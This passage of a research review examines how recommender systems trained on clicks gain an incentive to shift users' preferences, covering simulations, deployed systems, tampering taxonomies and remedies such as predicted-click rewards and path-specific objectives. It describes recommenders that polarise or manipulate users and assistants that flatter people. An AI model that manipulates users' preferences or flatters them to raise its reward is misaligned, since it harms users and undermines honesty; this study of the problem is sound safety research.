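Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, the recommender puts an article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict that click. If the user's type is interested in the top article, users of that type become more likely to return. Showing the article also slightly raises the type's interest in that kind of article, whatever the user thought of it. The simulation therefore contains both covariate shift and concept shift, whichever training method the recommender uses.

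The experiment consisted of 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Each trial had 20 learners, and both sets used the same random seeds. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

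Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy, because a more accurate recommender might shift users more simply by showing them more of what they like. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and with more shift above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that selection favoured learners for changing their users, though a direct test would also need a version in which users could not change.

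The simulation makes it unusually easy for learners to benefit from driving users away. A new user arrives at every step no matter how many have left, and the learners compete on accuracy, so losing a user carries no penalty. The pattern also held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests and the initial mix was roughly even. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that population-based training of a small network does not resemble the deep reinforcement learning in recent recommenders, which is partly why they ran their own simulation.

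Context swapping did not work here. It made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without that training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this setting because the copies start with identical users and then diverge, so what works in one may not work in another. A real platform would probably have the same difficulty, since its users differ from the outset.

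Even a successful remedy would only hide the incentive to change users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to *preserve* them, and they often prefer the first. People change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument, and a recommender that acted to prevent this would also be objectionable.

### Horizons in deployed recommenders

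There is little published evidence about how far ahead real recommenders plan. Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare and that few are adequately documented. The recommendation systems in the survey come from papers published in 2019 and 2021, and current systems may differ.

The YouTube system that Chen and colleagues described used reinforcement learning to nominate videos, which a separate model then ranked together with nominations from other sources. The nominating system counted watch time over the following 4 to 10 hours. A keen viewer can easily see more than nine recommendations in that time, so a change as quick and lasting as the one in the worked example could produce a net gain in watch time within that period, but a change of opinion that took weeks could not.

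This system's training probably also limited its ability to learn long plans. It trained on logs from other recommenders, with a correction for which video the new policy would choose in a logged situation. The correction did not account for how often the new policy would bring users into that situation or what it would show them afterwards. The system could still credit a video for making people watch more of whatever came next, but a plan that needed several coordinated videos would be harder to learn. One version of the correction raised watch time by 0.85%, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the discount factor, so their results don't show whether planning ahead contributed to the increase.

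Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, used reinforcement learning to decide how much exposure to give new products. Each step was a day and the discount factor γ was 0.5, so sales a week later counted for less than 1% of sales today. The system tracked products instead of people, so it could learn that showing a new product today leads to sales tomorrow, but it had no record of how any one shopper's tastes were developing. In a one-week test, it raised page views of new products by 8.67%. The learned estimate of future value was part of the score used to rank products for each request, so the ranking model was less myopic than it looked from simply sorting products by score.

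At Facebook, a reinforcement learning system took over some decisions about whether to send users notifications, because the earlier predictor could not account for benefits that arrive long after sending. Facebook's engineers had a tool that checked beforehand whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. If no recorded feature both responded to the system's actions and predicted reward, they could treat the problem as a bandit. This is close to running the path test on data. Engineers who follow the tool use reinforcement learning only where the system can raise its reward through something it affects, which may be as harmless as the number of notifications a user has received that day.

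A platform can also lengthen its horizon without changing the recommender's training. Companies compare versions of a recommender on live users and keep the better one. Rawat reports tests of five days at YouTube and a week at Taobao, and at YouTube each successful version became the baseline for the next. This is an outer loop similar to the one in population-based training. If each user stays with one version throughout the test, a myopic version that happens to make its users click more by the end of the week has an advantage, and the company may unknowingly select it for that reason. Reassigning users to a version at every visit would work like context swapping and weaken the effect. But it would also make it harder to detect versions that gradually lose users' trust, and detecting them is one of the main reasons to run long tests.

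## Preferences as part of the environment or part of the reward

A recommender with a longer horizon counts more of the user's later clicks, but those clicks may not be worth having, because the user may want different things by then. Anyone who models influenceable preferences therefore also has to decide whether to treat them as part of the environment, where they affect what the user does, or part of the reward, where they determine what counts as success.

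### Clicks as a fixed reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans put preferences in the environment. Engineers write the reward as a fixed, explicit rule, such as one point per recorded click. Preferences are a hidden parameter of the transition function, because they affect how likely the next record is to contain a click. A recommender that shifts preferences therefore changes how the user behaves but not the reward rule.

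In reward-function tampering, a system raises its reward by changing how its reward function evaluates outcomes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it is a mistake to class social manipulation as a form of this tampering. They report that earlier work on tampering suggested this classification, which seems natural because the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns any reward.

In an invented example of reward-function tampering, a video service scores a day's viewing as w × (minutes of news) + (1 − w) × (minutes of entertainment), where w is the system's estimate of how much the user values news. The true value is w* = 0.8, so 10 minutes of news and 50 of entertainment should score 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18. If the system words a questionnaire so that the user's answers lower the estimate to 0.2, the same day scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42, even though the user's viewing and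 preferences have not changed. In user tampering, by contrast, the scoring formula stays the same but the user's viewing changes.

| | Reward-function tampering | User tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | The intended reward parameter, w* | The user's preferences, θ |
| What it governs | How much an outcome is worth | How likely each outcome is |
| What the system can change | Its estimate w, but not w* | θ itself |
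| Explicit estimate of the variable | Yes | Usually none, though the click record contains indirect evidence |
| Path to reward | Action → estimate → reward | Recommendation → θ → click record → reward |

Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore describe user tampering as a kind of transition tampering, a category that the earlier work discussed much more briefly.

### Uninformativity

The classification matters because remedies for one problem may not work for the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans find that three of the proposals they examine for preventing reward-function tampering rely on an assumption called uninformativity. Under this assumption, the true hidden parameter at one step does not affect the state at the next, so the diagram can have no arrow from that parameter to that state.

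Satisfying this assumption would mean deleting the arrow θ(x) → S(x+1) from the recommender's diagram. But users' interests affect their clicks, which make up most of the record S. Designers could satisfy the assumption by keeping every sign of past success out of the state, but the system could then no longer connect its recommendations with their results, so reinforcement learning would not work. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that no recommender of this type can satisfy the assumption.

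The two paths in the table suggest why these remedies fail when the arrow is present. The remedies stop a system from gaining by corrupting its own estimate of the reward parameter, but a click-counting recommender has no such estimate. It gains when the user's real interests produce real clicks, and protecting an estimate does not block that path. One further proposal, which rewards the clicks that a frozen click model predicts, does not require uninformativity, and they consider it more promising but unfinished.

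Their argument is convincing for a system whose reward is just a count of clicks. But if the designers count clicks as evidence of what the user values, a recommender that changes those values also changes the standard for judging the clicks. A model with a fixed reward rule can't represent this second effect.

### Reward functions that change with the person

Carroll and colleagues make room for it with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

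⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of cognitive states θ that the person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next external state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′).

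Separate functions make it possible to ask how a person in one cognitive state would evaluate something that happens while they are in another. For example, someone may say today that they wouldn't want a betting app to send them offers even if they became a keen gambler, an opinion that an ordinary reward function can't represent.

R_θ contains the rewards that a good reward-learning method would infer for the person in state θ. Carroll and colleagues concede that such a method would pick up biases and passing impulses along with considered preferences. They doubt that anyone will find a reliable way to separate the two, or that a person has one true reward function.

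A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the total of R_θ over all steps, whatever state the person is in at each step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the designer can use it, but otherwise someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating policies.

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the system at each step either shows him the theories, which makes him a believer, or leaves him alone, which makes or keeps him a non-believer. As a non-believer, Bob gives 10 points to a step without the theories and −100 to a step with them. As a believer, he gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them. If Bob starts as a non-believer, the totals over three steps are as follows.

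| Who evaluates the three steps | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a non-believer | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the policy that is best for the non-believer is worst for the believer, as the first two rows show. The other two rows are possible ways to settle the disagreement, and both favour converting him.

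### What engagement training adds up

The third row is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

A platform can pursue this objective without deliberately choosing it. Carroll and colleagues argue that because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time, recommenders trained with reinforcement learning implicitly maximise something close to real-time reward. Their argument depends on treating engagement as the user's evaluation, which platforms do whenever they use it as the reward. It also assumes, among other simplifications, that the click history reveals enough about the user's state.

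Summing the rewards gives the system an incentive to influence Bob, because his objection as a non-believer counts only at the first step. Later rewards don't depend on the preferences he had when he objected.

Carroll and colleagues point out that inferring that Bob is better off converted, because 100 is more than 30, assumes that well-being adds up over time and that a point from the believer is worth the same as a point from the non-believer. The conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. If we divide the believer's scores by ten, each later step with the theories scores 10, the same as a step without them would have scored from the non-believer, and converting Bob never raises the total at any horizon. Bob's behaviour doesn't determine how the believer's points should be weighed against the non-believer's. Clicks do have a common unit, but it measures what the platform receives,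 which is no reason to think that a click is worth as much to the user after the change as before.

They also construct a case in which maximizing real-time reward favors influence, even though the person prefers inaction in both states. In the original state, the person gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. In the influenced state, they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Over three steps, inaction throughout yields 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction yield 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The equivalent in a recommender would be a feed that makes someone click more on everything by showing them posts they like less at every stage. This seems a stronger objection than Bob's case because it doesn't depend on thinking that conspiracy theories are bad for anyone.

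### Scoring by the original preferences

One option, called *initial reward*, is to score every step by R_{θ₀}, the reward function the person started with. The first row of the table shows that this protects Bob if he starts as a non-believer. If he starts as a believer, it produces the lock-in described earlier, in which the system keeps showing him the theories. Carroll and colleagues add that if he lost interest on his own, the best policy under this objective would be to win him back. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, since a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same.

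Maximising initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it uses as its standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, which he now rates at −10 points per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his initial preferences favour being a poet.

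A third example uses Overcooked, a cooperative video game about running a kitchen. A person and a robot earn points for finished soups, and the person also enjoys some jobs more than others. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much they prefer carrying onions to serving plates. Delivering an onion moves θ to (1 + θ)/2, so someone who starts at 0 is at 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so an onion-lover has more to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues reason that a robot maximising real-time reward would block the plates until the person gave in and carried onions. They reason that a robot maximising initial reward would prevent a plate-lover from ever picking up an onion, even when doing so would help the team, because the person might come to like carrying onions.

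In the kitchen, the person's preferences, θ, determine how they score an outcome and affect which job they do next. Scoring outcomes by the person's original preferences removes only the effect on scoring. The robot's action can still change θ, and so change what the person does, how many plates they serve, and the reward under the original preferences. By the path test, that admits an instrumental control incentive on the person's preferences. In Bob's case, the lock-in was a side effect because only the system acts and his beliefs don't influence what happens next. A recommender's users do act, so fixing the preferences used for scoring protects them fully only if the score also stops depending on what they actually do.

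### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts as a non-believer with at least three steps to go, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Show the theories | Leave him alone |
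| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Show the theories | Push him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are at that step, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
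| Myopic reward | The person as they are now, with later steps ignored | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The last objective, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, for every reachable θ, its expected total reward under R_θ is at least as high as that of doing nothing. ParetoUD selects an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy improves on for one version of the person without doing worse for another. It can recommend action even when these versions disagree. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about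 which career is better, but both would prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them.

Such agreement is rare in their examples. Showing Bob the theories even once lowers the non-believer's total, so only inaction passes. Constrained real-time reward also leads to inaction in most of the cases they consider. Overall, they find that each objective either permits influence that people would probably not want or is so cautious that the system hardly does anything. The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers thought plausible. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail on a real platform.

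Three of the objectives also need a definition of doing nothing, which is hard to give for a recommender because the feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of amplification on social media most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the neutral baseline, while others use random recommendations or no platform at all. Whether a policy passes the test can depend on which baseline is used.

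The same comparison applies to chat assistants trained on user feedback. In the standard method, people compare finished answers and training favours the kind they choose. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They think this may help explain why assistants flatter people or sound more authoritative than they should. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial wishes could instead encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

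### The same recommender in both descriptions

In the example with two posts, showing the calm post first yielded 1.0 expected clicks, while showing the inflaming post first yielded 1.1. When preferences are part of the environment, this comparison is enough to predict what a well-trained system would do.

If preferences are part of the reward, the same click probabilities become evaluations. A calm user gives the first post 0.5 if it is calm and 0.3 if it is inflaming, and gives the second post 0.5, so the calm opening is worth 1.0 in total and the inflaming one 0.8. Scoring both openings by the inflamed user's standard requires knowing how an inflamed user would have rated the first post. The platform's log doesn't contain this, because every user in the example was still calm at that point. Suppose the ratings are 0.2 for the calm post and 0.9 for the inflaming one. With 0.8 for the second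 post, the totals are 1.0 and 1.7. The user would therefore object to the inflaming post beforehand and approve of it afterwards. The recommender's total of 1.1 adds the calm user's 0.3 for the first post to the inflamed user's 0.8 for the second.

The two descriptions make consistent predictions about what the trained system will do. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective for a DR-MDP, an ordinary MDP whose state includes the full history has exactly the same optimal policies. They argue that merely adding θ to the state and keeping a single reward function either implicitly chooses real-time reward or leaves the objective unchosen. Kasirzadeh and Evans's description is simpler and requires less data for finding out whether a recommender could gain by changing its users. But it can't represent the calm user's objection to what happens after the change, so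 a designer who wants to take that objection into account needs the other description.

### Influence that people welcome

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge now, but once she has exercised, she feels energetic and is glad of it, and she would want the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana's case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her and the conspiracy recommender to stop, although some would call the nudge paternalistic. The numbers alone don't distinguish the two cases, and a large platform faces both kinds at once.

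Philosophers have met the same difficulty with government nudges. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Paul and Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Diana's trainer would pass this test, but so would Bob's recommender, since Bob is pleased with the result once he has become a believer. Pettigrew's stricter version requires people to agree both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends that idea to many steps, and it rules out both the recommender and the trainer.

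The stricter test handles new tastes badly if clicks are the only evidence. The beginner's guitar lesson attracts clicks 30% of the time, compared with 40% for the music video. On those figures, someone who doesn't yet play would score the lesson followed by an ordinary item at 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and two ordinary items at 0.8. If the music video is the default, the lesson fails the test, however happy the user would be to have learned the guitar. But if asked directly, the same person might well say that they would love to learn. The test could then allow the lesson, but only because the designer had replaced clicks with a more considered judgement. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the user may be the main reason to build educational software or a therapy chatbot.

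### When clicks and considered wishes differ

Users can disagree with their own clicks even if their preferences never change. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models a user as having two parts. A deliberate part (system 2 in psychology) decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part (system 1) determines for how long. The algorithm maximises the length of engagement. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but keeps listening once a favourite singer comes on.

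The listener can influence the algorithm by refusing some of what it offers. Suppose they always accept calm music and then play five tracks on average, but play ten when they accept the singer. If they accept the singer with probability f, offering the singer yields 10f tracks on average and offering calm music yields 5, so they need to bring f below one half for the algorithm to favor calm music. Each time they refuse the singer, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Other listeners who really do want the singer make this harder, because they affect what the algorithm offers by default.

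Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests, while the algorithm in effect aligns other users with its own objective. The critical horizon can be long, but a signal that takes users a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, can shorten it considerably. The model assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, which favors both the users and the algorithm.

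Strategic refusals also make it harder to treat clicks as real-time reward. The listener who skips the singer may be enjoying the song but skip it to affect what comes next. A system that records the skip as dislike will give this listener the calm music they want, but it will wrongly learn that they dislike the singer, which will matter when they finish work and want to hear the singer.

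## Designs that remove the incentive to change preferences

Designers can't prevent what people read from influencing them, but they can choose how to compute the recommender's reward. Some designs therefore leave users as easy to influence as before, but ensure that changing their preferences doesn't increase the reward.

### Reward by predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In the altered diagram, the utility is the number of clicks that a separately trained click model predicts, and the arrows into it come from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's influenced opinions, but no directed path leads from those opinions to the utility, so the path test rules out an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

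The direct path from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the recommender still has an incentive to show posts that suit the user's original preferences. In the example with two posts, the click model scores both openings as if opinions were fixed, so the recommender opens with the calm post. It gets 1.0 real clicks, while a recommender trained on real clicks would have got 1.1.

This recommender can't gain by changing what the user does, because engineers freeze the click model and nothing the user does afterwards affects the predicted clicks. The Overcooked robot that maximised initial reward, by contrast, could gain by changing what the person did.

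The design works only if the click model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Suppose engineers train the model on whole sessions and give it the previous post as an input. It will correctly learn that people click on the second post with probability 0.8 after an inflaming one, and the inflaming opening will score 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 again. The diagram looks the same as before, because the arrow from posts to predicted clicks now includes the effect of the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

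The researcher Koen Holtman discusses the difficulty of training such a system in a reply to *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's critique of the design. Carey and colleagues suggest either assuming that posts don't affect one another or learning from data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman answers that the assumption is false in practice, and that showing each user one post would work but would severely limit the training data. A platform whose users each see 200 posts a month would have one usable record for every 200 it collects now.

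Holtman also doubts that a platform can learn one person's original opinions accurately from that person's clicks alone. The platform would have to pool clicks from many people, for example by sorting users into interest groups. But in pooled data, it is hard to separate the opinions people arrived with from those they formed on the platform.

### What the recommender gives up

Holtman illustrates the benefit of the design with an example about cat and panda posts. A recommender picks a sequence of five posts, and each post appears as a link at the bottom of the one before. The user either clicks on the link or leaves the site. Users click on a cat link 50% of the time and on a first panda link only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda link.

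The expected totals follow from these figures. The last column is what a click model of the original user would predict.

| Sequence | Expected real clicks | Expected clicks by the original user |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender trained on real clicks shows pandas, and one trained on predicted clicks shows cats. The second column also shows that the design loses the platform more than half of the clicks it could have had. The loss was far smaller in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where tampering raised clicks by roughly 6%. How much a platform loses depends on how easily its users' preferences change and how much more they click afterwards.

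The user may also lose something, because the reward gives no credit for any new taste, even a harmless one such as liking pandas. It therefore discourages recommending a beginner's guitar lesson.

### When tastes change anyway

A frozen click model also fails to track changes that the recommender did not cause. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider a user who independently becomes interested in politics and clicks more often on the few political posts the platform shows. A recommender with an outdated model would keep showing few of them, which serves the user poorly. Suppose this user's chance of clicking on a political post rises from 0.1 to 0.5, while the chance for sport stays at 0.3. The frozen model still ranks sport first, so the platform loses an average of 20 clicks for every hundred sport posts it shows in place of political ones.

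A better click model would track the changes in a user's preferences that would have happened anyway and ignore those the recommender caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans list this as an unsolved problem, because the model would have to simulate the natural changes without depending on the user's actual behaviour. Click logs are little help, since a sudden run of clicks on politics looks the same whether an election or the platform caused it.

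### Retraining as a hidden path

Kenton and colleagues show that retraining the click model on recent clicks, the obvious repair, can create a connection that is missing from the causal influence diagram. They extend the diagram to a *mechanised* graph, in which every node is paired with a mechanism, the rule that produces the node's value. The mechanism for the posts is the recommender's policy. For influenced opinions, it is how people change their minds after reading posts, and for the utility, it is the formula that computes predicted clicks.

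An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second while all the other mechanisms stay fixed. The change has to come before training, so that the recommender can adapt to it.

If engineers change the click formula to double the predicted clicks for sport and then retrain the recommender, its policy changes, so an arrow runs from the formula to the policy. Kenton and colleagues call this arrow terminal because the policy would respond even if predicted clicks had no further effects. They use the terminal arrow to identify predicted clicks as the system's goal.

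If how people react to posts changes while the formula is held fixed, the policy stays the same, because influenced opinions don't enter the reward. There is therefore no direct arrow from people's reactions to the policy, which agrees with the path test.

But if engineers fitted the formula to past clicks, as they commonly do, it depends on how people reacted. This adds an arrow from reactions to the formula. With the arrow from the formula to the policy, it completes a path:

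how people react to posts → click formula → policy.

Kenton and colleagues say a system influences the world in a goal-directed way if it adapts its policy to the effects of its actions, as this recommender does. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different click model, without the arrow from reactions to the formula. But the ordinary diagram is the same for both models, so nobody could tell from it which one the engineers had built. Kenton and colleagues raise the same doubt about other work that relies on such diagrams, including an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper.

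How much of the incentive returns probably depends on the click model's inputs. If they include earlier posts, the retrained model will predict more later clicks after inflaming posts, so the incentive fully returns. If the model contains only an average click rate for each user and kind of post, no post can score higher because of its effect on clicks on the next one. The recommendations will still follow any tastes they have created, because each retraining fits the model to those tastes, but the recommender never chooses a post with fewer predicted clicks in order to create them. Calling it "goal-directed" seems too strong in that case, unless another part of the training process rewards what happens after a retraining, as an outer loop of selection could.

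A platform might largely avoid this problem by retraining only on data from a small group of users who get a chronological feed. Their clicks would reflect outside influences, such as elections and job changes, but not the recommender's choices. The platform could learn from this group how tastes drift on average without the recommender, but not how a particular user's tastes would have drifted.

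### Influence without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman question whether a click model can learn what the original user would do. Their example is a mobile game in which an algorithm picks a new player's first opponent and is rewarded by the amount the player then spends. If the opponent is skilled and carries an expensive weapon, the player loses, decides that the weapon made the difference, and buys it. To remove the incentive to change the player's preferences, designers score each match by what the player would have bought if the match had left their ranking of the weapons unchanged but still had its other effects.

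"Everything else" includes what the player learned about the game. Suppose the cheap and expensive weapons are equally good swords. A match against either teaches the player the same skills. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheap sword after either match, so the two matches now score the same and the algorithm has no incentive to choose or avoid the flashy one.

Suppose instead that the expensive weapon is a mace, which is no better than the sword but needs different skills. A player who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and starts learning to use one. The table shows two models that could predict the player's spending, with invented prices of 5 for the sword and 20 for the mace.

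| What the player has learned | Player's ranking | Occurs in the data | Prediction if spending depends on ranking | Prediction if spending depends on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword skills | Weapons equal | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace skills | Mace better | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace skills | Weapons equal | No | 5 | 20 |

Both models fit the data perfectly, because no player learns to use the mace without also overrating it. But the altered reward for a mace match comes from the last row. If the algorithm has learned that spending depends on skill, it predicts earnings of 20 and keeps promoting maces as it did before the designers altered the reward.

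A larger dataset would contain a few players who belong in the last row, but they might be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The algorithm would then choose everyone's matches based on this artist's behavior. News readers present the same problem. Someone who reads twenty angry posts about immigration may come away both angrier and more familiar with the names and events, and a click model could attribute the later clicks to either.

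The team that proposed the design agreed that a system can influence opinions without an incentive to do so, especially when opinions and utility are statistically dependent. They renamed the "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive" to emphasise the difference between having influence and having an incentive to use it. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating opinions.

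Simple side effects remain even with a perfect click model. Holtman, in his reply to Armstrong and Gorman, points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, they will change whatever the system chooses. In the panda example, if 60% of users instead clicked on their first panda link, a recommender rewarded by predicted clicks would show pandas because the original user prefers them. It would produce just as many panda enthusiasts as a recommender with an incentive to change preferences.

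### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues give a more general design, which can follow changes in the user that the recommender did not cause. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part S, which the system may freely act on, and a delicate part Z, such as political beliefs. The price of an asset may be delicate too, since moving it on purpose can be illegal.

The method from Farquhar and colleagues is meant for delicate state that is also stable, meaning that accidents are unlikely to damage it. They compare such state to work stored in a program that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before erasing it. Few people will erase their work by accident, but an attacker can easily type the words.

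The recommender scores a candidate action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the total reward if it takes action a now and follows its expected policy later, while the delicate state develops as it would have after a default action ā. (The full definition subtracts the score of the default action, which doesn't affect the choice.) The definition of an instrumental control incentive used the same kind of substitution to detect an incentive, and here it becomes the objective.

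If the default in the two-post example is a calm post, the scores are the same as with fixed opinions. If the news inflames 40% of users regardless of what they read first, the scores rise to match those for self-drifting preferences. A frozen click model would not capture this effect of the news.

The method cuts every arrow in the diagram that runs from the system's actions or the robust state to later delicate state, so no path leads from a recommendation to the user's preferences. Cutting only the arrows from actions would not be enough, because a recommendation could still affect opinions through the clicks it produces.

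Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the resulting behaviour with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective, whose default leaves the person on the path, takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with this kind of objective would show more politics to someone who became interested in it independently, but would not make them interested to get clicks.

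Designers still have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trustworthy default policy. Where that is impossible, designers can specify a rule for how preferences usually drift, or keep them at their starting value. The latter amounts to using a frozen preference model, so reward by predicted clicks is a special case of the method. In every case, the estimate must not depend on the current action or on anything that action affects, because that would restore the incentive to change preferences.

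### Why experiments cannot measure the objective

An experiment can measure a path-specific effect over a single step, but generally not over several. Measuring it over several steps would require a user whose clicks respond to one recommendation while their preferences develop as if they had seen another, and no such user exists.

Suppose users see either post A or post B first, and half of them click on whichever they see. A click makes the user interested in the topic and also goes into the record, which determines the second recommendation. The user clicks on that recommendation exactly when the record matches their interest. In any experiment, the record and the interest match because they come from the same click, so everyone clicks on the second recommendation.

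To score A with B as the default, the recommender needs both the record that A would produce and the interest that B would produce. If the same people would click on A and on B, the record and the interest match for everyone, and the expected number of second clicks is 1. If the people who would click on A are exactly those who would ignore B, the record and the interest never match, and the expected number is 0. An experiment gives the same results for both populations, because nobody can see both A first and B first.

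The problem arises because the first click affects later reward along two paths. The objective keeps the path through the record and removes the path through the user's interest. Farquhar and colleagues take the general condition from a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl.

In a simulator, designers can avoid this problem by running the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers. Outside a simulator, they need further assumptions, such as that what a user would do in one situation is independent of what they would do in the other. The example shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. A wrong estimate makes the recommendations worse, but it doesn't restore the incentive to change preferences as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action.

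### The content-recommendation test

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training had favoured recommenders that changed their users. They treated users' interest in each type of article as delicate state. They treated loyalty, which determines how often each type of user comes back, as robust because they think it is fine for a platform to win loyalty through good service.

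Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations per step, and the outer loop ranked the recommenders every ten steps. Farquhar and colleagues changed only the score used for this ranking. They scored each recommender on its performance with users whose interests did not depend on its recommendations, rather than with its actual users. One version kept interests at their starting values. Another simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly stronger at every step.

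Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary population-based training, and the random-recommendation version slowed it marginally more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and the extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had tried as a remedy, reduced drift early on by slowing the learning but led to more drift in the end.

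The experiment changed only the incentive and kept the same users and recommenders, so it comes close to the direct test missing from the earlier work. The slower drift is fairly good evidence that the outer loop had been selecting recommenders for their effect on users.

But users' interests still drifted after the incentive was removed. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because these simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topic more often, so it changes their interests faster, even without an incentive to do so. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the users' interests were not stable, and removing the incentive was not enough to make the system safe. The researchers also could not say how much drift would have been right, because they had no standard for what the users should like.

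The simulator made it easy for the researchers to read each type of user's interests and compute what a recommender would have scored if those interests had been different. A real platform can't directly observe its users' beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the obstacles to using the method. Designers would also have to draw the right causal graph and decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues consider an ethical question.

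### Assuming fixed preferences and scoring as if they were fixed

A frozen click model can contain exactly the same numbers as a model whose designers believe that preferences never change, but the designers use it differently. Leaving preference changes out of a model protects users only if the reward doesn't depend on those changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learner had no variable for preferences but still learned to polarise users, because its reward came from their real clicks.

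The two groups of designers would also react differently to errors. Suppose a few users in Holtman's example get panda posts for some other reason, and click three times as often as the click model predicted. Designers who believe preferences are fixed will treat this as a fault in the model and retrain it on the new clicks, which can restore the incentive to change preferences. Designers who chose to score recommendations as if preferences were fixed will have expected the error and will leave the model alone, because they want a standard for judging recommendations and accept that it predicts users' behavior poorly.

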